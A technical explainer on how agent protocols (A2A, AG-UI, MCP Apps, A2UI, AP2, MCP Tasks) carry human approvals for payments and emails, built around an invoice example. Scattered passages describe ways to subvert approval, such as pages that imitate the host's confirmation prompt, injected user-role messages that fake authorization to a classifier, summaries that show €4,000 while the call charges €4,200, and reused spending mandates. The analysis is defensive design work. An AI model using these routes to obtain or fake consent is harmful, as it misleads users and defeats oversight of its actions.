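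The guide's sample function waits for terminal input and displays the fixed prompt "server asks input>" without the remote agent's question. A developer who copied it would have to add the question so that users know what they're answering. AG2 also leaves the question out of the final response. This makes the response tidier, but a user who reads only the result won't see that an answer along the way shaped it.

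By default, AG2 waits indefinitely for the function to return. A missing reply therefore doesn't count as consent, at least on the client's side, but the work may never finish. Developers can set a time limit.

AG2, however, reports authorization requests to the client program as an error, and the developer is expected to supply the credentials and retry. It groups this error with those for failed, rejected and canceled tasks, so a program that handles the whole group in one way would treat an authorization request as a failure. Retrying by sending the original message again would start a second task. The first might still continue once its credentials arrive, so the invoice could be paid twice.

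a2akit's *Task Lifecycle* documents another framework, in which the remote agent's developer pauses a task with one command for input and another for authorization. After the user replies or sends credentials, the task returns to *submitted* and waits for a worker, the program that carries out tasks, to pick it up again. A screen that displays the raw state would show the user's half-finished payment as newly submitted, moments after they answered a question about it.

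## AG-UI: event streams and interrupts between agent and screen

AG-UI connects an agent to its front end, the web page or app that the person has open. It covers how a paused task reaches the user's screen, which A2A does not. A run consists of one request from the front end and the stream of events sent in response. All the runs in a conversation belong to the same thread.

CopilotKit started AG-UI with the framework makers LangChain and CrewAI. It announced version 1.0 of the protocol on 30 September 2026, according to the list of company posts shown beside *Introducing Channels SDK* (Baranwal and Tarbert, 2026). According to AG-UI's changelog, earlier versions defined the format of each event, but the rules for handling events existed only in the TypeScript client's code.

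### The event families

The table follows AG-UI's *Events*, with the subagent events that version 1.0 added.

| Family | What the events report | What the front end does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Run life cycle | A run has started, finished or failed, with optional named steps in between | Shows and removes progress indicators |
| Text messages | Pieces of a message | Joins the pieces in order |
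| Tool calls | The tool's name, its inputs in pieces and its result | Shows the call and fills in the details |
| State | All the shared data, or changes to it | Replaces or updates its own copy |
| Activity | Structured progress, such as a plan or a search | Draws a panel and updates it |
| Reasoning | The part of the model's reasoning that the agent makes visible | Shows it apart from the answer |
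| Subagents | Delegated work has started, finished or failed | Groups the work by agent |
| Raw and custom | Events from another system, or ones a developer invented | Handles the ones it recognizes |

State is data that the agent and the front end share, such as a list of invoices and the status of each. A snapshot contains all of the state and replaces the front end's copy. A delta contains only the changes, such as a new status for one invoice. If a change doesn't fit the front end's copy, the front end can request a new snapshot.

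The application also sends state back to the agent with each new run, so it can let the user correct a figure in the shared data instead of describing the correction in chat. While a tool's inputs are still arriving, Microsoft's integration can display them as changes to the state. This makes the screen feel faster, but a supplier's record may look updated before the tool has run.

Reasoning events often contain only a summary. A separate event can attach encrypted reasoning to a message or tool call. The front end stores and returns this reasoning but cannot read it. The agent may use this to record why it chose particular inputs, so the explanation can pass through the user's device without the user seeing it.

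### One tool call, event by event

Suppose the user asks vendor A's assistant how much invoice 204 is for.

| | Event | Main content | What the screen could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `RUN_STARTED` | `run-1` | "Working" |
| 2 | `TOOL_CALL_START` | `get_invoice`, `call-1` | "Looking up an invoice" |
| 3 | `TOOL_CALL_ARGS` | `{"number":` | No change |
| 4 | `TOOL_CALL_ARGS` | `"204"}` | "Looking up invoice 204" |
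| 5 | `TOOL_CALL_END` | `call-1` | No change |
| 6 | `TOOL_CALL_RESULT` | Harlow Ltd, €4,200 | The supplier and the amount |
| 7 | `TEXT_MESSAGE_CHUNK` | "Invoice 204 is for €4,200." | The assistant's reply |
| 8 | `RUN_FINISHED` | Outcome: success | "Working" disappears |

Events 2 to 6 carry the identifier `call-1`, so the front end can join the two halves of the input and attach the result to the right call, even if other calls are running at the same time.

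Event 5, `TOOL_CALL_END`, has a misleading name. It means that the agent has finished sending the tool's inputs, not that the tool has finished running. A front end that shows a tick at this point would report success before the result arrives.

A payment that needs approval starts with the same kinds of events. If the screen shows "Paying invoice 204" as soon as `TOOL_CALL_START` arrives, the user may think the money is already being sent, when the agent has only proposed the payment. The front end can't distinguish a proposed payment from one in progress until the run ends.

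### How a run stops to ask a question

The front end has no way to send the agent a message in the middle of a run. An agent that needs an answer therefore ends the run with an open question, which AG-UI calls an interrupt, and the next run brings the answer. AG-UI's *Interrupts* describes the sequence, shown here for a payment:

1. The agent proposes a call to `send_payment` and streams its inputs.
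2. The agent sends snapshots of the conversation and of any state it will need to continue.
3. The agent sends `RUN_FINISHED` with the outcome `interrupt` and a list of one or more questions.
4. The front end shows the questions, and the user answers them.
5. The front end starts a new run on the same thread. Its request includes a `resume` list, which gives the identifier of each interrupt and the user's answer.
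6. The agent makes the payment, sends the result and ends the second run with the outcome `success`.

The snapshots come first because some frameworks resume by restoring a saved copy of the paused program, while others rebuild the context from the messages and state. AG-UI requires both kinds to produce the same behavior at the front end.

As in MCP since July 2026, neither side has to keep a connection open while the user thinks. An MCP client then repeats its original call, whereas an AG-UI agent continues from the call it has already proposed, without sending the proposal again.

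An agent can also ask the user a question without an interrupt, by calling a front-end tool, a function that runs in the user's application and might open a confirmation window. A run that stops for such a call ends as a success, and the answer arrives among the messages of the next run. The agent may list the unanswered calls, but AG-UI doesn't require it to. A front end that shows "Done" after every success could therefore show it while the user still has a question to answer.

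### What an interrupt contains

Every interrupt has an identifier and a reason. There are three standard reasons.

| Reason | When the agent uses it | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| `tool_call` | It needs a decision about a particular tool call | The identifier of that call |
| `input_required` | It needs information to continue | A schema for the answer, which AG-UI recommends |
| `confirmation` | It needs a yes or no that doesn't concern a tool | A schema is optional |

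Developers can add their own reasons for an interrupt, and a front end that doesn't recognize a reason must still display the question. If the agent includes a message written for the person in the interrupt, the front end can show that.

The response schema describes the answer the agent expects, so the front end can build a form from it. The agent may check the answer against the schema but doesn't have to. An interrupt can also have an expiry time and extra data for the framework's own use.

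The link to a tool call gives the front end the proposed action in structured form, which A2A doesn't guarantee. It already has the payee and the amount from the tool's inputs and can show them next to the question. If it shows only the message, the user has to rely on the agent's description. AG-UI doesn't require the message to match the tool's inputs, so the message could say €4,000 while the proposed payment is for €4,200.

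### Rules for answering

Each answer names the interrupt it belongs to, so nobody has to guess what a "yes" refers to, as can happen in A2A.

The front end must return the answers to all of a run's open interrupts together. In one of AG-UI's examples, an agent needs approval to send three emails, and the user approves two and abandons the third. The answers go back in a single list, and the agent sends the two approved emails. According to *Pausing the Agent for Input*, CopilotKit's interface component records each answer and resumes the run once every interrupt has one. A user who approves an urgent email and leaves the other two for later has therefore sent nothing, but may assume the urgent email has gone unless the screen shows that it is still waiting.

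While interrupts are open, the agent must also return an error if the front end sends anything on the thread that doesn't address them. This prevents the conversation from moving on while a payment is waiting for approval, but it also means a user can't simply ask why the invoice is €200 higher than the order before deciding. To send the question, the front end has to settle or abandon the approval in the same request, and the agent may then need to ask for approval again. In A2A, by contrast, the user can reply to a paused task with a question.

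AG-UI's rules originally barred a front end from answering an interrupt after its expiry time, and from sending anything else until it had dealt with that interrupt. Read literally, these rules left the thread stuck. AG-UI's *Interrupts and Resume*, a September 2026 draft of the rules for version 1.0, fixes this by letting the front end abandon an expired interrupt, though it still can't answer it.

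The draft therefore never treats silence as an answer. But it lets the agent's developer decide how abandonment affects the work, so an agent could still continue without a response. An interrupt without an expiry time can stay open indefinitely.

AG-UI also requires agents to handle repeated answers safely. If the connection drops and the front end sends the same approval again, the agent shouldn't pay the supplier twice. But in TanStack's open-source AI toolkit, the server rebuilds the list of open questions from the history that the client submits. The server therefore doesn't have to store anything, but TanStack warns that this approach doesn't protect against replays. A developer who uses it for payments needs a separate record of which approvals the server has already acted on.

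### Approving an email with changes

AG-UI's recommended format for approvals lets the user correct a tool's inputs as well as accept or refuse them. In the official example, an agent proposes an email and the user rewrites the body. The version below applies the same format to the invoice.

The assistant proposes a call to `send_email` with these inputs:

```json
{
  "to": "accounts@harlow.example",
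  "subject": "Invoice 204",
  "body": "We will pay €4,200 on Friday."
}
```

It then ends the run with an interrupt:

```json
{
  "type": "RUN_FINISHED",
  "threadId": "harlow",
  "runId": "run-5",
  "outcome": {
    "type": "interrupt",
    "interrupts": [
      {
        "id": "ask-1",
        "reason": "tool_call",
        "toolCallId": "call-9",
        "message": "Send this email to Harlow Ltd?",
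        "responseSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "required": ["approved"],
          "properties": {
            "approved": { "type": "boolean" },
            "editedArgs": { "type": "object" }
          }
        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `editedArgs` field in the schema shows the front end that it may offer editing. The user notices that the amount is wrong, rewrites the body and approves the email. The front end starts the next run with this answer:

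```json
{
  "threadId": "harlow",
  "runId": "run-6",
  "resume": [
    {
      "interruptId": "ask-1",
      "status": "resolved",
      "payload": {
        "approved": true,
        "editedArgs": {
          "to": "accounts@harlow.example",
          "subject": "Invoice 204",
          "body": "Our order was for €4,000. Please correct the invoice."
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The edited inputs completely replace the original ones, so the front end has to send the address and subject again even though the user changed only the body. This makes deletions unambiguous. If the user removed a colleague who was copied on the original email, a system that merged the two versions could put her back, because a missing field would look like an unchanged one.

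Full replacement also makes an incomplete answer riskier. The schema in the official example doesn't require any of the fields inside `editedArgs`, so an answer with only the new body would pass the check and leave the email without a recipient. A developer can prevent this by marking the necessary fields as required.

The agent sends the edited email and reports the result under the original identifier, `call-9`. Three records then make up the audit trail:

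| Record | Run | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| `TOOL_CALL_ARGS` | `run-5` | The email that the agent proposed |
| The answer in the `resume` list | `run-6` | The user's decision and the edited email |
| `TOOL_CALL_RESULT` | `run-6` | What happened, for example "Sent" |

Someone checking the history later needs all three records. The agent doesn't resend the inputs in the second run, so a screen that combines only the first and third records would show "We will pay €4,200 on Friday" with the label "Sent", although the user had removed that sentence.

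The trail also doesn't prove that the agent used the edited version. The result contains whatever the tool returned, which may be only a confirmation. To be certain, a company would have to compare the user's edits with the email service's records.

The three records don't identify the approver either. By October 2026, AG-UI had added an optional metadata field to each answer. This field could hold a signature showing that nobody has altered a person's decision, but the protocol doesn't define the signature or require one.

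### Why refusing and abandoning are different

An answer in AG-UI has the status of either `resolved`, if the user responded, or `cancelled`, if the user left the question without giving a meaningful answer. A refusal counts as a response, so it has the status `resolved` and the payload `{"approved": false}`.

This separates whether the user answered from what they answered. The same two statuses work for every kind of interrupt, including a request for a tax year, where "refused" would have no clear meaning. If the schema allows it, a refusal can also include details such as a reason or a better date. The agent can act on those details, whereas an abandoned question gives it no information beyond the lack of a decision.

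Software has to read the payload to distinguish a yes from a no. An agent that checks only for "resolved" would send an email the user had refused to send. MCP forms have the same weakness, but MCP also has a separate *decline* response.

Button labels can cause confusion too. A user who presses "Cancel" under a proposed payment probably means "don't pay", but a front end may treat the click as abandoning the request without answering. The agent could then reasonably ask again, and the user would wonder why their refusal had no effect. Separate buttons for "Don't pay" and "Decide later" would be clearer.

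### What the stream leaves out

AG-UI can show a user a great deal, but only what the agent's software sends. Each framework has its own internal events, and software that AG-UI calls a bridge translates them into the protocol's format. If the bridge doesn't translate an event, the front end gets no sign that it happened.

For example, the AG-UI integration in the agent framework Agno at first sent no state events, so a front end couldn't use them to follow an agent's changing state. Agno added them on 5 June 2026, according to its *Track agent state from AG-UI front-ends* (2026).

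A September 2026 draft of the AG-UI specification recommends that applications get explicit consent before a tool call with side effects, and forbids them to present an action as approved when it wasn't. The draft acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce either principle, so an agent that pays an invoice without asking still produces a valid stream.

When an agent passes part of a job to a subagent, the subagent's messages arrive in the same stream as the main agent's, which makes delegated work harder to follow. AG-UI's *Subagents* describes how an agent can label each event with the subagent that produced it. Without labels, messages from three subagents working at once would all appear to come from one agent.

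The labels also help with approvals. An interrupt can carry the identifier of the subagent that raised it, so the user can see which one needs approval. The agent can also report that subagent as suspended, which lets the front end show it as waiting instead of finished.

But agents don't have to announce or label their subagents, and the integrations that support these features leave them off by default because an older front end fails when it receives an announcement it doesn't recognize. A newer front end also removes the labels when it connects to an agent that reports an older version, even if another system upstream added them. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, sends no state updates while a subagent is active, since they would give only a partial view.

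In the invoice chain, the procurement agent's work appears on the user's screen only if vendor A's assistant turns the status reports it receives over A2A into AG-UI events. The assistant could show the work as a subagent or a progress panel, or show nothing until the task ends.

The transport can also drop information. According to AG-UI's documentation, the protocol's compact binary format can't carry some events, including tool results, reasoning and activity. A front end that relied on this format would lack the third record of the audit trail.

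### Which frameworks support interrupts

The AG-UI project names Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle as adopters and lists integrations for LangChain, CrewAI, Google's Agent Development Kit, Pydantic AI, LlamaIndex and other frameworks. Anthropic released an integration for its Claude Managed Agents in August 2026. These claims come from the project and from CopilotKit, which sells products built on the protocol, and they don't show how many applications use AG-UI.

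Frameworks that support AG-UI also don't necessarily support interrupts. In July 2026, AG-UI's table of interrupt support listed only two frameworks, LangGraph and Amazon's AWS Strands. Others have announced support for interrupts or approvals, including Agno in *Handle more human-in-the-loop patterns in AG-UI* (2026).

| Framework | What its makers or AG-UI's report | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Converts its own approval requests for AG-UI | By March 2026 |
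| Agno | Wider support for confirmations, input and feedback | 14 July 2026 |
| LangGraph | Structured interrupts, off by default | July 2026 |
| AWS Strands | Structured interrupts | July 2026 |
| CrewAI | Interrupts, and labels for work by different agents | 18 August 2026 |
| Mastra | Interrupts and subagents | 24 August 2026 |

As of July 2026, LangGraph agents by default announced a question with a custom event called `on_interrupt`, which a front end built for the new structured format may not handle. Developers had to switch on the structured version. According to AG-UI, some older front ends stop resuming runs once they receive the structured outcome, so the default protects applications that already work.

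A newer front end that looks only for the structured outcome could show the user a finished task while the agent is waiting for approval, because AG-UI treats a run that ends without an outcome as a normal completion. An older front end can make the same mistake if it ignores the outcome field and treats every `RUN_FINISHED` as the end of the work.

CopilotKit's component avoids this by recognizing both formats. Developers who build their own interface have to do the same, because how a question reaches the front end still depends on the agent's framework, as CopilotKit's *Headless Interrupts* explains.

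Developers may also have to upgrade the server and the client together. TanStack's migration guide tells them to do this for version 1.0 of its toolkit, which treats tool approvals as AG-UI interrupts. In May 2026, TanStack claimed that the toolkit was the first to comply fully with AG-UI in both directions, for version 0.0.52 of the protocol.

Version 1.0 can't resume runs that paused under earlier versions, so TanStack advises developers to finish or drop them before upgrading. If a run is paused until a user approves a payment, the developer has to either wait for the answer or abandon the run and have the agent ask again.

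## MCP Apps and A2UI: interfaces supplied by agents, and what the user approves

With AG-UI, the application's developer designs the screen where a question appears. MCP Apps and A2UI let an MCP server or an agent supply part of that screen. MCP Apps is an extension that lets an MCP server send a small web page for the host to display in the conversation. A2UI, which Google started, is a format in which an agent describes a form or panel and the application draws it with its own buttons and fields.

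MCP Apps and A2UI can both give a person more information than a plain prompt. For example, a page can list every line item of a long invoice next to the original order. The drawback is that whoever asks for the approval also decides what the person reads before giving it.

### How a click becomes a tool call in MCP Apps

*SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) proposed the extension to keep hosts from adding interfaces in incompatible ways. It drew on MCP-UI, a community project, and on OpenAI's Apps SDK. The specification became stable on 26 January 2026, and MCP's July 2026 release includes it as an official extension. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* lists Claude and ChatGPT among the applications that display these pages. In hosts that don't display them, the tools still work but return text.

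Suppose vendor C's payment server supplies a page for approving invoices:

1. The server lists the page under an address that starts with `ui://`. The metadata of its `review_invoice` tool points to that address.
2. The model calls `review_invoice`. The host fetches the page and loads it in a sandboxed iframe, a frame inside the host's window with restricted permissions.
3. The host sends the page the tool's inputs and, once the tool has run, its result.
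4. The page shows the payee, the amount and an "Approve" button.
5. The user clicks the button. The page's code sends the host a `tools/call` request for a second tool, `send_payment`.
6. The host makes any checks of its own, forwards the request to the server and passes the result back to the page.

The model takes no part in the last two steps. A server can also reserve `send_payment` for the page, and the host must then leave it out of the list of tools it gives the model. That would prevent a planted instruction from getting the model to make the payment, a protection `confirm=true` failed to provide for deletions. But by default both the model and the page can call a tool, so the server's developer has to set the restriction.

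A tool's result can contain text for the model and structured data for the page. The host doesn't add the structured data to the model's context, which keeps large tables out of the conversation, but the two versions can disagree. If the text gives the amount as €4,000 and the structured data gives it as €4,200, a user who sees €4,200 on the page and asks the assistant to double-check it gets an answer based on €4,000.

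### What the sandbox can't prevent

The sandbox prevents the page from accessing the host's content and cookies, and the host must block connections to any domain the server hasn't declared. These restrictions limit what a hostile page can steal or damage, but they don't restrict what it displays. Salomon and colleagues list phishing among the threats and acknowledge that a page can still show misleading content.

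Their remedy is for hosts to mark clearly where the server's frame begins and ends. Other features of the extension make the frame harder to notice, because a server can ask for no border or background and a host can let the page use the host's colors and fonts. A page with these settings could closely imitate the host's confirmation prompt. The host can refuse to remove the border, which seems wise for any server that handles money.

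Servers have to declare their pages in advance, so a host can inspect the code before anyone sees it. Details such as the payee and amount of a payment arrive later, so the host can check how the page will display them but not the values themselves. A later draft by Salomon and colleagues lets a server send new security settings with the page, and these override the settings in the server's list. A host that checked only the list could have approved different settings from the ones that apply.

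### How a click becomes an event in A2UI

Google's *Introducing A2UI* explains that running code written by a language model can be a serious security risk. An A2UI agent therefore sends data instead of code. The application keeps a catalog of components that its developers trust, such as cards, buttons and text fields, and the agent can request only those components. The project page describes A2UI as an early public preview. As of June 2026, version 0.9.1 was in production use and version 1.0 was a release candidate.

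The invoice approval would go like this:

1. The application tells the agent which catalogs it supports.
2. The agent creates a surface, which is an area of the screen, and names the catalog it will use.
3. The agent sends a list of components, including a line of text and a button. It sends the data, such as the payee and the amount, in a separate message.
4. The application draws the components in its own style.
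5. The user clicks the button, and the application sends the agent an event with a name such as `approve_payment`.
6. The agent decides what to do about the event. It may then call a payment tool.

When A2UI travels over A2A, the event returns to the agent as an A2A message. The application doesn't see the tool call that follows, because the agent makes it elsewhere.

| | MCP Apps | A2UI |
|---|---|---|
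| Wording | The server | The agent |
| Layout | The server, inside a frame whose size the host can limit | The agent, using components from the application's catalog |
| Colors and fonts | The server, which can adopt the host's | The application |
| Data on the screen | The server's code picks it from the tool's inputs and results | The agent supplies it, and the user can edit it where a field allows |
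| What the click sends | A tool call | An event |
| Who makes the payment call | The page, through the host | The agent |

Agents can't insert code into an A2UI form, but they still write its text. Google advertises that the result "always feels native to your app". For approvals, this has a drawback as well as a benefit, because the user may mistake a remote agent's words for the application's own. MCP Apps at least puts the interface in a frame whose boundary the host can mark.

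The A2A extension for A2UI also allows another agent, rather than a person's application, to render the form. An agent can therefore send a valid form and receive a valid click event with no assurance that a person looked at the form.

### What makes an approval faithful

An approval is faithful if the action uses the values the user saw. A payment amount appears in at least three places: on the screen, in the tool call and in the bank transaction. The amount must be the same in all of them, and so must the payee. If the user edits a value before approving, the tool call and the transaction must use the edited value.

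The screen also has to show the values that matter. In the earlier example of the changed bank details, the prompt was accurate but left out the account number.

A faithful approval can still be careless. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Security researchers have also shown that approval dialogs can mislead people about the action they are approving. Faithfulness is therefore a minimum requirement, but software can check much of it.

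Timing can break the match even when no program is malicious. While a model is still writing a tool's inputs, an MCP Apps host may send the unfinished inputs to the page, closing any open brackets so that the page can parse them. If the model has written only the first two digits of the amount 4200, the page receives 42. Salomon and colleagues forbid pages from relying on partial inputs for critical operations, so a payment page should keep its button disabled until the complete inputs arrive.

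A2UI applications face a similar problem. According to Google, its development kit repairs incomplete model output so that components can appear while the model is still generating it. The application also processes an agent's messages one at a time, which could briefly put a new description above an old amount. The specification recommends processing a whole list of messages before redrawing the screen. Its stated purpose is to prevent flicker, but this also protects a user who is about to press "Approve" from acting on such a mismatch.

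A separate update may arrive just as the user clicks, so the user may have seen €4,000 while the agent's latest figure is €4,200. An application can guard against this by sending back the values on the screen at the time of the click, and the agent can refuse to pay if they differ from its own. In A2UI's booking example, the confirm button defines only an event name, `confirm_booking`, so a developer who wants this check has to make sure that the date or the amount comes back too.

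### When the summary shows €4,000 and the call carries €4,200

Harlow Ltd has sent an invoice for €4,200, although the order was for €4,000. The page from vendor C's server takes its summary from the order and its payment call from the invoice. This could be fraud, but it could as easily be a programming mistake. The user sees:

```html
<p>Pay Harlow Ltd €4,000?</p>
<button>Approve</button>
```

When the user clicks, the page sends:

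```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "invoice": "204",
      "payee": "Harlow Ltd",
      "amount": 4200
    }
  }
}
```

The host can best catch the mismatch when this request arrives. It can show its own prompt with the amount from the call, and a user who has just read "€4,000" has a fair chance of noticing that the figure is now €4,200. Inspecting the page's code might have revealed earlier that the summary and the button use different fields, but the code may be long, and a dishonest author can make it hard to follow.

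The server could also catch an accidental mismatch, because it supplied both figures. It can record the amount it sent for display and reject a payment call with a different one. This doesn't protect the user from a malicious server, which can receive a call for €4,000 and charge €4,200 anyway. The call would look correct to the host, and only the bank could show the true amount before the payment goes through.

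In A2UI, the agent might send the same mistake as a line of text and a button (the surrounding message is omitted here):

```json
[
  {
    "id": "summary",
    "component": "Text",
    "text": "Pay Harlow Ltd €4,000?"
  },
  {
    "id": "approve",
    "component": "Button",
    "child": "approve-label",
    "action": { "event": { "name": "approve_payment" } }
  }
]
```

The separate data message contains the other figure:

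```json
{
  "path": "/payment",
  "value": { "payee": "Harlow Ltd", "amount": 4200 }
}
```

These messages can pass validation because a schema checks the text's type but doesn't compare the text with the data. The application could compare the two itself, since it has both in machine-readable form. A more reliable method is to add a card component for payments to the catalog. The card would take the payee and the amount from the data, put them into a sentence written by the application's developer, and return the same values with the click. The catalog for payments would also have to leave out free text, or the agent could place "Pay only €4,000 today" directly above the card.

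Even with the card, the agent can receive approval for €4,000 and then call the payment tool with €4,200. The application cannot catch this. The agent's own host could show a confirmation prompt, but in the invoice chain that prompt would appear at vendor B.

An MCP Apps host can therefore log the exact call but not what the page displayed, while an A2UI application can keep the exact description of the screen but not the call. Someone investigating the €200 difference needs a record of both the call and the screen.

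### Do clicks take the same path as direct tool calls?

MCP's maintainers claimed in their announcement of the July 2026 revision that every action from an MCP Apps page "goes through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call". The claim is correct about the route, because the page can reach the server's tools over MCP only through the host, and its request has the same format as one the model proposed.

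MCP Apps allows hosts to ask for the user's approval when a page calls a tool, but does not require them to. The original announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025) said only that hosts "can require" explicit approval for these calls. Under the stable specification, a host MAY block a page's messages or ask the user for further approval. For tool calls in general, MCP recommends that a person always be able to refuse. A host that prompts the user when the model proposes a payment, but not when a page does, could still conform to the extension.

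For a payment or a deletion, the host's second prompt is worth the extra click because it is the only part of the exchange that the server didn't write. Developers may understandably want to skip it, since the user has just pressed "Approve" and asking again looks redundant and adds to approval fatigue.

A host that uses the path fully can make several checks:

- It can confirm that the server allows pages to call this tool, and it must reject the call otherwise.
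- It can read the tool's inputs and apply its own rules, such as a spending limit.
- It can consult the tool's annotations, if it trusts the server.
- It can log the call for a later security review.

None of these checks covers the words on the page. Like any `tools/call` request, this one doesn't show whether a person approved it, so the page's code can send it as soon as the page loads, and the log would look the same as if someone had read the page carefully first.

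A page can also ask the host to add a message to the conversation in the user's role. The host should preserve that role and may ask for consent first. If the host doesn't ask, the page could add "Yes, pay the full amount", and the model would read this as the user's instruction. The model might then propose the payment through the ordinary path, where a classifier looking for the user's authorization would find it in the conversation. A host can reduce this risk by showing the text to the user before adding it, or by marking it as coming from the page.

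A page can also update the background information that the model will use in later turns, and the host doesn't have to display the change. Model Context Protocol also describes a page that can ask the host to do something through the user's other connected tools, such as schedule a meeting, if the user consents. The consent prompt matters even more here, because the page can affect more than the server that supplied it.

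A host could fill part of the gap in the audit trail by storing a screenshot with each approved call, to show later what was on the user's screen. Salomon and colleagues chose plain HTML partly because software can take screenshots of it, and they list a screenshot interface as a possible future addition.

### The European rule that ties a code to amount and payee

Banks in the European Union have faced the same problem when customers approve online payments. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) adds a requirement called dynamic linking to strong customer authentication, in which customers prove their identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. This authentication generates a code that the bank may accept only once.

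Under dynamic linking, the bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering throughout the process. MCP Apps has no similar protection for the contents of a server's page.

Suppose the user approves €4,000 on the page from vendor C's server and the server then asks the bank to pay €4,200. If the payment needs strong authentication, the bank shows €4,200 and Harlow Ltd, and the user gets a second chance to notice the difference. If someone raises the amount after the user has confirmed it with the bank, the authentication code no longer works. These checks don't depend on what the page displayed, because the bank itself links the user's approval to the transaction.

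The exemptions leave out many of the payments that an agent is likely to make. Banks may skip strong authentication in these cases, among others:

| Exemption | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Low-value online payments | Up to €30, with either no more than €100 in total or no more than five payments since the last authentication |
| Trusted payees | The payee is on a list that the payer has already confirmed |
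| Recurring payments | The same amount to the same payee, after the first payment |
| Business payments | A dedicated process for corporate payers that regulators accept as equally secure |
| Low-risk payments | The bank's fraud rate, the amount and a real-time analysis all meet set limits |

A company that pays Harlow Ltd every month may well have put it on the trusted list. The bank can then accept the €4,200 without asking anyone, and the page's incorrect summary would be the only one the user sees.

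Dynamic linking also depends on the payee's name leading to the right account. A fraudster can break that link by replacing the account number but keeping the name "Harlow Ltd". Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that a proposed Payment Services Regulation would make more credit transfers subject to a check that the payee's name matches the account. The regulation still needs the European Parliament's approval.

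The rule applies to payment providers, not to companies that build agents. It works partly because two values capture most of what matters about a transfer. An approval to delete files or restart a server would need its own list of values to protect, and neither MCP Apps nor A2UI defines one.

### Signed purchases in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies a similar idea to purchases by agents. It replaces a simple click with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user authorized. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent is buying, and a Payment Mandate, which covers paying for it. According to AP2's project page, working groups at FIDO, an industry body for authentication standards, will carry out further standardization.

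AP2 requires a *trusted surface*, a screen that obtains the user's informed consent and doesn't use a language model. The shopping agent can prepare the mandates, but it can't draw the screen on which the user approves them. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes the steps for a user who is present, shown here for an order of office chairs:

1. The agent chooses the chairs, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with a total of €4,200.
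2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows the details, verifies the user, for example by fingerprint, and signs the mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the user's payment details, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, who compares the mandate with the checkout and starts the payment.
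6. The payment processor verifies that the payment belongs to this checkout, and the agent receives signed receipts.

If the agent told the user in chat that the chairs cost €4,000, the trusted surface would still show €4,200. Both mandates also contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short value calculated from its contents that in practice changes whenever they do. If anyone changed the checkout after the user approved it, the hashes wouldn't match, and the merchant would have to reject the mandate. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable code for these checks, even at companies that otherwise use a language model.

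An earlier version of AP2 called the record of a specific purchase a Cart Mandate. *AP2 Human-Present*, an issue filed on the project's code repository, reported a gap in how that version linked the cart to the payment and verified the link. A correctly signed payment can still belong to the wrong cart, so checking each signature on its own isn't enough.

The mandates are only as reliable as the trusted surface. A signature doesn't prove that the user read the total, or that the screen displayed it properly. AP2 also allows one company to play several or all of the roles. The company behind the shopping agent can run the trusted surface and sign with its own key, and the merchant then has to trust that company's claim that the user approved.

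### Buying while the person is away

If the user won't be at the checkout, they approve limits in advance. Suppose the user allows the agent to spend up to €4,500 on chairs by Friday. The trusted surface signs these limits as *open* mandates, which name the agent's key so that another agent can't use them. When the agent finds suitable chairs, it signs *closed* mandates for that exact purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment company check that the purchase falls within the limits.

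The definition of a faithful approval has to change here, because the user never saw the final values. A price of €4,200 is within the limit, even if the user expected to pay about €4,000. AP2 can show that the merchant and the payment company applied the same limits the user saw. It also shows which kind of approval was given, by recording whether the user or the agent signed for the exact purchase. A `tools/call` request from an MCP Apps page does not include this information.

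Each limit needs a precise definition and a method for checking it. A maximum price is easy to check, but "only if it's a good deal" isn't. If a merchant can't tell whether a purchase meets a limit, it can return an `unresolved_constraint` error so that the user is asked to approve the exact checkout. This is safer than letting the agent interpret its own instructions.

An agent could also try to use the same €4,500 allowance twice. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a rule that depends on the agent obeying it is weak protection by itself. The merchant or the payment company would need a record of which mandates the agent has already used.

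In the invoice chain, the agent that receives the user's instructions isn't the one that pays. AP2 could in principle let one shopping agent pass a mandate to another, but the current specification leaves this out of scope. Even if vendor A's user signed a limit of €4,500, vendors A and B would still have to agree on how vendor B's agent may use it.

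## MCP Tasks and A2A cancellation: following, stopping and redirecting delegated work

A person who approves a long job may later want to check on it, stop it or change it. An ordinary MCP tool call makes this difficult, because the client sends one request and waits for one result. Tasks, an MCP extension that Amazon contributed, lets a server immediately return a handle that the client can use to check the job's status, answer questions or request a stop. A2A builds tasks into the protocol. AG-UI has only runs, and a front end has few ways to affect a run that has started.

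### How an MCP task runs

Suppose vendor B's procurement agent has 40 approved invoices and asks vendor C's payment server to pay them as one batch. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the extension's specification, the exchange goes like this:

1. The client calls `pay_batch` and declares in the same request that it supports tasks.
2. The server decides to handle the call as a task. It stores the task and returns a handle.
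3. The client sends `tasks/get` every few seconds, and the server returns the current status.
4. If the server needs an answer, it changes the status to `input_required` and includes the question in its next reply to `tasks/get`.
5. The client sends the answer with `tasks/update`. The server acknowledges it and continues.
6. When the work is complete, the reply to `tasks/get` contains the result that the original call would have returned.

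The handle might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "task",
    "taskId": "786512e2-9e0d-44bd-8f29-789f320fe840",
    "status": "working",
    "statusMessage": "Paid 0 of 40 invoices",
    "createdAt": "2026-10-05T10:30:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-10-05T10:30:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 5000
  }
}
```

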